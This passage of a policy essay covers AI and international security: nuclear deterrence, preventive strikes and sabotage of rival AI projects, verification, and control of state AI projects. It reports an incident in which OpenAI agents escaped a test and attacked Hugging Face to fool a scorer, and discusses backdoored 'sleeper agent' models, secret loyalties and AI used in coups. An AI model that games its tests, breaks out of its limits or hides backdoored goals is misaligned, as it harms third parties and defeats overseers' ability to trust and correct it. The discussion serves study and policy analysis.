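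The essay also describes how a state with the lead in AI might get around deterrence by making many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, while using AI to persuade the other side's officials that resistance is hopeless. But nobody could be sure which demand would provoke a nuclear response, and AI advisers could help the other side recognise the manipulation. Fearon accepts that near-universal mind control would defeat deterrence, but considers it fanciful.

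### Launch on warning and automated retaliation

A false belief that AI had made a disarming strike possible could be enough to cause a nuclear war. Two other contributors to the RAND collection stress this danger. Karl Mueller argues that leaders will act on what they expect AI to do, even if they are wrong. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent.

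Some nuclear states are already moving towards faster responses. In 2024 Russia announced a policy that allows it to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable information that a massive air and space attack is crossing its border. A Chinese military document permits retaliation before enemy warheads land, and China has been building the satellites and radars this requires. American policy also permits launch on warning, although a White House official said in 1997 that the United States would wait for detonations. Pimpale thinks this probably still applies.

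Waiting gives leaders time to discover mistakes. In 1980 a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a report that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned the report was a false alarm. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to trust the warning.

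A small increase in yearly risk adds up over decades. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that a false alarm led to a launch, the chance over 50 years would be about 5%. If shorter decision times raised the yearly chance to 1%, the 50-year chance would be about 39%. Nobody knows the true figures. A country that trusts its submarines to survive can wait before responding to an alarm, so even an exaggerated claim that AI could find them might make its leaders less willing to wait.

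Faster mobile launchers would have more road accidents, and giving more officers the authority to launch would make an unauthorised attack more likely. Goldstein and Salib fear that states might also build "dead hand" systems, which would launch automatically unless someone stopped them at regular intervals. Such a system could deter an attacker who planned to kill the country's leaders, but it could also start a war if the people responsible for stopping it lost communications or made a mistake.

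In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster takeoff would make this worse. Kreps thinks a long period in which states cannot tell how powerful their rivals' AI is would be especially dangerous, so quick and open progress could help. Brundage expects speed to make developers and governments careless. Kreps's argument depends on openness, because if progress were fast but secret, states would be just as uncertain and would have less time to strengthen their arsenals.

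### Pledges to keep humans in control

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In late 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress also called for a human to remain involved in nuclear decisions.

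The nuclear states have been less willing to accept a demand from other countries. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against. China did not vote against the resolution. ETV Bharat reported that 75 countries made a similar appeal in early December 2026 at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

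Any of these promises would be hard to verify, because no government lets its rivals inspect its nuclear command software. They also mostly concern the final decision and leave room for AI in the systems that detect and interpret an attack. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that AI will be increasingly integrated with nuclear command. A president with five minutes to accept or reject an AI system's warning would formally be in control but have little chance to check whether the warning was right.

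## Would rivals attack, sabotage or bargain?

A state that feared a rival's AI project would almost certainly spy on it and might well sabotage it. It would be much less likely to openly attack a nuclear-armed rival, because its leaders would have to think that waiting was almost as dangerous as nuclear war. A bargain could remove the reason to attack, but the United States and China have so far agreed only to discuss AI and to warn each other about incidents.

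### When attacking now beats waiting

A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. In 1995 Fearon explained why such an attack can be rational even though war harms both sides and a deal would leave them better off. For a deal to work, the rising state would have to promise not to use its future strength to demand better terms, and nobody could make it keep that promise once it was stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

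Let S be the value of what the states are fighting over, and C the cost of war to the declining state. Its chance of prevailing is p₁ now and p₂ later. Fighting now is worth p₁ × S − C. If the state waits, it will have to accept a deal that reflects the later balance of power, worth about p₂ × S. Attacking now is therefore better if

(p₁ − p₂) × S > C

Suppose the stakes are worth 100 units and a conventional war does 20 units of damage. If the rival has nuclear weapons, suppose an attack also has a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war that does another 1,000 units of damage. The expected damage from attacking is then 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 120 units.

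| Expected change in the chance of prevailing | Loss from waiting | Rival without nuclear weapons (cost 20) | Rival with nuclear weapons (cost 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 45% | 5 | Wait | Wait |
| From 50% to 2% | 48 | Attack | Wait |

Nuclear weapons prevent the attack in this example, but the result depends on what leaders believe. With a loss of 48, leaders would favor attacking if they put the risk of nuclear war below 2.8%. If they thought subjugation was as bad as nuclear war, the stakes would be 1,000 instead of 100, and they would accept a risk of up to 46%.

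A strike on data centres would cost less than a full war but might not work. If it had a 50% chance of preventing the near-total shift, its expected benefit would fall from 48 to 24. If leaders also thought the shift itself was only 50% likely, the benefit would fall to 12, less than the cost of even a conventional war.

Slow change also makes war less likely. If the same shift took ten years, the rising state could make a concession each year to compensate its rival for the power lost that year. In a fast takeoff, it might not have time to offer any concessions.

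The best-known attacks on weapons programmes hit countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, partly because they did not expect a Chinese bomb to change the balance of power much.

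### RAND's estimate of the danger

In their RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. They considered the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders thought conflict with the rival was inevitable. This last belief matters because a state has little to fear from a stronger neighbour that it trusts.

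An analysis of three scenarios concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One likely reason is that a state with a monopoly might expect its AI to protect it from retaliation, whereas a state that was behind would be attacking an increasingly powerful opponent.

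The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, quickly and permanently. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, takes this finding to mean that explaining to politicians how powerful AI could become may help them prepare but may also convince them that they must attack. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has often warned governments about powerful AI.

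Some American analysts already discuss such attacks. Jacob Stokes has written that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to reaching AGI first, the US government should consider military strikes on the data centres involved, including strikes before China succeeded. By Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, the decision would depend on whether American leaders thought they could strike without starting a general war.

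### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there could slow American AI without any attack on American territory. Suppose American AI computing power would grow 2.5-fold a year without a war, and the war cut off all new chips. After one year, the United States would have 40% of the computing power it would have had without the war, and after two years 16%. If research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, research would run at 63% of its expected speed after one year and 40% after two. Factories elsewhere, including those Taiwan's TSMC is building in Arizona, would reduce the loss.

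China would probably gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip factories. They depend on machines, chemicals and software from several other countries, which would stop supplying them. China could still benefit from destroying the factories if the United States lost more than China did. Export controls make this more likely, because the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it loses when production stops. However, China claimed Taiwan long before AI chips existed, and an invasion would put far more at risk than China's AI industry.

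A war over Taiwan could also make other attacks more likely. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that strikes on American data centres would seem less extreme if the United States and China were already fighting.

A long interruption in chip supplies might delay takeoff by years if it came before AI could do most AI research. If it came later, better software could keep progress going on the chips developers already owned.

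### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce superintelligence, and that this threat would discourage every state from trying. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

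MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state attacks before its rival finishes its project, rather than retaliating after being attacked. The attacks would start small and escalate if the rival carried on.

| Step | What the attacker does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Follows the project through spies and hacked networks | The evidence may be ambiguous |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly corrupts a training run, or damages power lines and cables | The developer can repair the damage and start again |
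| Open cyberattack | Disables data centres or their power supply | Operators can disconnect systems before the attack spreads |
| Strikes on data centres | Uses missiles, drones or bombs | There may be hundreds of targets, and the victim may retaliate |
| Wider attacks | Hits targets unrelated to AI | The conflict may become a general war |

The lower steps need little new preparation. Intelligence agencies already spy on AI companies, and in 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily.

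The harder question is whether the threat would deter. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions drawn from research on deterrence. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so it shares the aim but doubts the method. The conditions are:

1. A state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line.
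2. Its rival can see when it crosses the line.
3. The rival can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival is willing to carry it out.
6. The punishment or delay outweighs what the state would gain.
7. The state's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a model, serving customers or doing AI research. MIRI notes that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training, for example by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge how the chips are being used and what the models can do from stolen documents and the opinions of the people who wrote them.

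Mistakes would be common even with good spies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival will automate its AI research this year. Suppose also that an intelligence agency would notice 80% of the time if this happened, and would raise a false alarm 20% of the time if it didn't. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

More than two-thirds of alarms would be false, which is a weak basis for bombing a nuclear power.

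Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could instead make a threat unrelated to AI, but that would be much closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with ordinary espionage and add inspections later.

Strong security would also make it harder for a rival to spy on or sabotage a project. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might therefore not want developers to reach SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states. A government cannot protect its model weights from Chinese spies while letting the same spies confirm that its project is harmless, so it would need some other way to reassure China.

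### Agreeing on a red line

Hendrycks proposed a red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design the next generation without people. That is the step most likely to start an intelligence explosion. MIRI thinks this line comes too late, since a state that crossed it might reach superintelligence before its rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time between crossing the line and reaching superintelligence at months to years.

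The line would also be hard to recognise, because automation happens gradually. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research, which few people would regard as grounds for an attack, but nobody has explained why 60% or 90% would be different. A project that had automated 99% of its research could keep a few people to approve experiments and claim it had not crossed the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence requires a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested this threat by shutting down the American power grid. The United States has also been deliberately vague about whether it would defend Taiwan. If China began with minor sabotage, the attacks would show what it would not tolerate.

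These examples are only partly convincing. A state that shuts down a power grid or invades an island knows it is doing something hostile. But a company that trains a better model may only want more customers, and its government may not realise that a rival sees this as a threat. Vague limits are much riskier when two sides disagree about what counts as aggression.

MIRI would put the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in very large data centres, both of which are easier to see than automated research. But such a line would also prevent much harmless AI development, and companies crossed it long ago.

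### Whether sabotage would cause enough delay

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM relies mostly on denial, but MIRI expects sabotage only to slow a project down.

Developers watch large training runs closely and regularly save copies of the model, so if they discovered that saboteurs had corrupted a run two weeks earlier, they could return to a copy from before the attack and lose about two weeks of training. Destroying hardware through a cyberattack is also difficult. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI chips are spread over many sites with different equipment and operators, so one attack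 would be unlikely to disable most of them.

MIRI also draws on simulation exercises in which participants played the United States and China. The participants often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI admits that the sample is small, and such games reflect the assumptions of the people who run them.

Physical attacks may not stop a rival's programme permanently either. Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He first made this objection with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They also argued that halting a project voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off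 as losing it to sabotage, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A state that expected attacks would have to spend money on protection, and might choose slower methods that worried its rivals less. If it ignored repeated warnings, its intentions would at least be clear.

A better defence of MAIM is that sabotage only has to delay the leading country by the length of its lead. If the United States were six months ahead and Chinese sabotage delayed it by six months, China would catch up without having to stop the American project altogether. But this fails if the United States delays China's project by just as much, because the gap would then stay the same.

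China might also weaken an American system without slowing it. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious behaviour in a model during training, or just claim that it had. American commanders would then hesitate to trust the model with weapons, even if engineers found nothing wrong.

### Whether the attacks would escalate

Mazarr and his colleagues warn that constant fear of a sudden breakthrough could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and might start a war by misreading an ambiguous one. MAIM depends on each side being able to strike first, whereas mutual assured destruction, as Mazarr points out, kept the peace because neither side could gain from doing so.

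Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that frightened states would attack anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation would give them time to stop. This is a fair answer if states would attack without MAIM, but if they would not, officially approving sabotage could make it more likely.

Attribution is another weakness. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that a state may be unable to tell who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter, because the risk of losing a project deters states no matter who causes the loss. But they also want rivals to signal growing alarm through early attacks, and the target can understand that signal only if it knows who sent it.

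Secret sabotage could even make war more likely, because both sides could expect to win. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems.

Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will work as its supporters predict. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months or more, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives

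0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are personal judgements, and the steps affect one another. For example, China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate. Delaney also thinks Russia might have more reason to attack than China, because Russia cannot compete in AI.

The 25% estimate is for sabotage that both delays American AI and makes the United States back down. Occasional sabotage is much more likely, since it takes few resources and is easy to deny. The evidence therefore supports MAIM more as a prediction that states will interfere with one another's projects than as a plan for keeping the peace.

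### How threats would change the pace of takeoff

Successful sabotage would slow a developer, and so would protecting against it. Suppose attacks kept a fifth of a developer's chips out of use, and protecting the rest took a fifth of its budget. The developer would have 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its original computing power. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, research would run at 80% of its original speed, and a year's work would take 15 months.

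As an intelligence explosion progressed, an interruption would set a project back further, and so would a pause for testing. A rival would therefore gain most by attacking late, but it would also have less time to notice what was happening.

The threat of sabotage could also speed up takeoff. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack might be able to prevent it. If American leaders expected China to be able to disable their data centres a year from now, they would have a strong reason to finish sooner. They might also hide their progress, which would leave China more uncertain and afraid.

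Experts disagree about whether developers should make their data centres harder to attack. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI over several protected sites, so that a rival would gain less by hitting any one of them. Mazarr wants similar protection, along with American and Chinese pledges not to attack each other's AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller likewise favour preparing for dangers on the way to AGI over winning the race or slowing it down. But Hendrycks and Khoja worry that heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

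The risk of attack might be highest while an underground data centre is being built. Israeli leaders worried in 2012 that Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow would soon be beyond their reach, and some argued for attacking before that happened. A rival could think the same way about a data centre two years from completion. There would be less pressure to attack if developers added protection gradually, before anyone was close to superintelligence.

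### Would a state project be a likelier target?

A centralised project would probably be a more tempting target than a company, because a rival would find it more threatening and could do more damage with each attack. Merging three developers would put their best researchers and chips in one project, so a single hidden flaw in their shared software could affect them all. Government ownership would also make the project look military, even if its aims were civilian.

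Company ownership gives little protection in wartime, however. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Companies are also doing more military work, so a rival could argue that a commercial data centre is a legitimate target. The difference between a company and a state project would matter more in peacetime, when a rival would have to decide whether AI development justified an attack at all.

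A state project would have better defences than a company's, and its government might retaliate more readily. The government would find an attack on guarded federal sites harder to dismiss than damage to a company's cables. A rival might therefore rely more on covert sabotage against a state project and hesitate longer before bombing it.

Delaney suggests that a government that accepted MAIM could build its data centres far from cities and essential infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. This isolation would also make attacking more attractive to a rival that wanted to limit the consequences.

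### What verification would require

Two states could avoid most of these dangers by agreeing to limit AI development, but each would need to know that the other was not cheating. Suppose they banned training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Doing such a run in 100 days would take about 290,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, running at 40% of their theoretical speed. That many chips would draw about 400 megawatts, which would be difficult to hide. But a state willing to take two years could do the same run with 40,000 chips, drawing only about 56 megawatts, roughly as much as 48,000 American homes.

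Inspectors would therefore have to know where most advanced chips were, which is easier for new ones because so few factories make them. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. In one kind of location check, a server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would show which country a chip was probably in, but not what it was doing.

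To check whether rivals were keeping an agreement on AI development, inspectors would need records of how developers used their chips. They could repeat small parts of a training run and check whether the results matched the records. Developers would want them to do this without seeing model weights or training methods, since an inspector could also be a spy. Both governments would have to trust the equipment used to run these checks and keep that information hidden.

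The limit would also become outdated as software improved. If the software level doubled every year, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve as much in two years as a run four times that size achieves today. A limit on training runs would not cover an intelligence explosion in which thousands of automated researchers improved software through many small experiments. An agreement to prevent that would have to limit automated research, and inspectors would need access to developers' internal work.

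The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, where they could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. AI is harder to inspect than missiles because a chip can switch within minutes from answering customers' queries to training a secret model.

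Verification would ease the commitment problem only while both states could still respond to cheating. Once one had superintelligence, its rival might detect a broken promise but be unable to respond. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could itself help states make binding commitments. For example, Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to create a replacement without that rule. China would still need proof that the rule worked and that the United States had no secret model without it.

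### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. The US government announced both on 25 September, after Trump met Xi. It called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", where "super intelligence" officially means AI in general. China's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

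A channel for incidents could prevent some mistakes. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, American officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But this works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. It is not yet clear how well the AI channel works, or whether officials have used it in an emergency.

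Neither arrangement limits the training of AI models. Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying on 26 September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for American restraint. Trump's position makes such a deal unlikely for now, and neither country has an inspection system that could support it.

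The leaders may next have a chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit, which the United States is due to host in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Promising to announce the largest training runs in advance would be more realistic than limiting them. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before test-launching long-range missiles. The agreement didn't limit the number of tests, but it made each side less likely to mistake one for an attack.

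## Who would control an AI built by or for a state?

The staff of a state's AI project would have to keep control of the AI, and citizens would have to keep control of the government that owned it. State ownership would probably make little difference to how well anyone controlled the AI, but it would make it easier for a few people to seize control of the state. Leaders now depend on thousands of soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. AI systems that obeyed every order would remove that limit.

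### Would a state project be more careful?

A company that stops to test its model may lose customers to a competitor. A national project with no domestic rival could use part of its lead for safety research, and its director could order a halt to a training run. Today, a government that wanted the same pause would have to persuade or compel several companies at once.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect a merger to help less than this argument suggests. Regulation could reduce racing between companies without a merger. Companies also compete to look responsible by publishing safety research and looking for faults in one another's models, and a merger would end that. A government that merged its developers to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead.

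NASA had no domestic rival in January 1986, but it still was not cautious about launching the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, recommended against launching in cold weather. NASA managers challenged them, Thiokol's managers gave in, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Much of the pressure to launch came from NASA's own schedule.

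A military project would carry a further risk because armed forces reward capability and obedience. An AI that carries out every order is only as safe as the orders it receives. Rewarding success can also teach an AI to cheat. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a great deal of time and computing power to spend on a task that might be impossible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Weapons design and military hacking routinely involve such tasks.

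Armed forces can run dangerous technology safely. The US Navy has operated nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 and reports no reactor accident, while Soviet submarines had several fatal ones, including those on K-19 in 1961 and K-431 in 1985. Both programmes were secret and military, but one difference is that a single American office has had authority over reactor design, training and operation. Its director now serves for eight years, which is long enough to resist pressure from commanders to move faster.

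A merged project would also lose independent checks on its mistakes. Suppose three companies use the same flawed training method, and each has a 40% chance of noticing the flaw. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

A single project with the same abilities would have only a 40% chance. The true difference is probably smaller, because the single project could improve its odds by hiring a larger safety team, and companies with similar methods may well overlook the same flaw.

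### What classification would have hidden at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

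OpenAI then let three investigators work on its premises for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Press reports had said that the agents wanted to steal the test answers, but the agents could already produce answers. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed their main motive.

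OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

If the agents had belonged to a classified project, the public would probably have learned much less.

| What the public learned | Who revealed it | If the project had been classified |
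|---|---|---|
| Someone had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Still public, since the victim was a private company |
| The attackers were OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | Probably secret |
| Why the agents attacked | METR and Redwood Research | Known only to people with clearances |
| OpenAI had missed warning signs | OpenAI | Known to managers and perhaps to Congress |

Voluntary openness also has limits. OpenAI restricted the outside investigation to one week of activity and to how the agents behaved. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, the agreement excluded, among other things, OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and OpenAI's plans to prevent another. The investigators took no payment, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and it left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. METR wants future investigators to trace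 misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, which The Decoder says could take weeks or months.

No outsider could force OpenAI to allow that, but a government inspector with a clearance and legal powers might get full access. The US Air Force holds two separate investigations after serious crashes, a confidential one to prevent further accidents and one with a public report. A state AI project could do the same.

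Governments have kept near-disasters secret for decades. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer concluded in 1969 that a single simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding, but the public could not read his analysis until 2013. Engineers inside the weapons programme could still learn from the accident, whereas many of the people who would need the lessons of an AI accident work for universities, other companies or other governments, and would not have security clearances.

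### One Western project or several

Forethought thinks merging the Western developers would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power, but Forethought considers the question very unclear.

A single project would have uncertain effects on racing and security. It would be easier to defend, but it might also provoke China and attract more spies. Forethought sees no reason the US government could not protect several projects, by providing the security itself or by requiring companies to meet a high standard.

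It is clearer that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove competitors, who have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would probably leave everyone else with weaker AI, since a monopoly has little need to sell its best models. It would also bring the project closer to the White House, because a president can work much more closely with one project than with five.

People who fear losing control of AI more than they fear dictatorship could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose a merger cut the risk of losing control by a fifth but raised the risk of a coup from 2% to 4%, and both disasters were equally bad. If the risk of losing control started at 9%, it would fall by 1.8 percentage points, and the merger would do slightly more harm than good. If it started at 30%, it would fall by 6 points, and the merger would do much more good than harm. Hadshar and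 Davidson put the risk of losing control below 10%, lower than many others do, and doubt that a merger would reduce it much.

Some people support a merger because they think it will happen anyway and want to design it well. Forethought disagrees that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers but may leave more than one. If AGI cost $100 billion to develop and brought in $250 billion, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. A government that worried about national security could rely on contracts and partnerships with companies instead.

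### How AI could help a small group seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a few people could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The simplest way is for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. He might not have to hide this, because it could begin as a reasonable-sounding rule that military AI must always obey the commander-in-chief.

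An executive, an engineer or a foreign spy could give a model a secret loyalty to them. The model would behave normally in tests and act on that loyalty only when it had a chance to help them. If AI systems trained their own successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated a simple kind of hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

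Auditors can sometimes find a model's hidden aims, but they need good access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden aim. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. A classified project would be especially reluctant to give outsiders that much access.

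A group could also gain power just by keeping the best AI for itself. If a project could run 20 million AI researchers, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI, officials could secretly use 1% of that capacity to run 200,000 expert AI planners, hackers and weapons designers, and few human employees would need to know.

Company executives could also attempt all of this, and government reviewers inside a company are one of the best protections against them. But a company has no army or police force, whereas a state project would put the army, the police and the most capable AI under the same leaders.

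Leaders who used AI to seize power might not keep it. To carry out a coup with AI, they would have to give it control of weapons and remove the people who could check its behaviour. An AI with aims of its own could then keep the power for itself.

### What refusal has prevented

Coups need many people to cooperate, and some have failed because too few did. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel soldiers seized Berlin, but civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank refused him money and workers went on strike. He gave up after four days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out and that he didn't do it. Yoon denied giving the order. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 against martial law, which ended about six hours after it began.

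Refusing an order does not always stop it from being carried out. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced and imprisoned him, and other units killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

A simple calculation shows why replacing people could matter so much. Suppose a coup succeeds only if 20 commanders all obey, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the coup succeeds with probability

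0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Suppose copies of one AI model replace all 20 commanders. The copies would all make the same decision, so the chance of success would rise to 90%, even though the model was as likely to refuse as each human. If three different models shared the work, the chance would be 0.9³, or about 73%. Real commanders' decisions are not independent, because they watch one another, but commanders are less alike than copies of a model.

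Besides refusing orders, people hesitate, warn others, leak documents and testify afterwards. A government that automated its offices could lose all of this before it automated any weapons. The change would take longer in the armed forces, because soldiers still operate most weapons and someone would have to build the machines to replace them.

An AI could also refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a person. If the model in the example refused 99% of them, all its copies would block the coup 99% of the time, compared with 88% for the human commanders.

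### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to use only AI agents that refuse to break a core set of laws, including the constitution and criminal law. They call the alternative "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their masters. They use an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who asked in a 2024 dissent what would happen if a president ordered a team of Navy SEALs to assassinate a rival. The president might be immune from prosecution, but the SEALs would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, a threat that AI henchmen would neither face nor fear.

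Less dramatic abuses would be harder to notice. AI agents at the tax office could audit a president's opponents without leaving any record of a decision to discriminate, so the victims would have no evidence of it to show a court. Fines and lawsuits would not be enough to prevent this, because many legal doctrines protect the government and its staff from liability.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if agencies first prove, in specified tests, that the agents follow the law. Congress would also have to make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights, because today's laws apply only to people and organisations.

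The proposal depends on developers being able to build such agents. An agent might obey the law only while it thought someone was watching, or stop obeying it when a user typed a secret phrase. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may fit AI badly. Many crimes require intent, which is hard to establish for a machine, and large numbers of agents might get around market-manipulation rules meant for human traders. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues describe law-following AI only as "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

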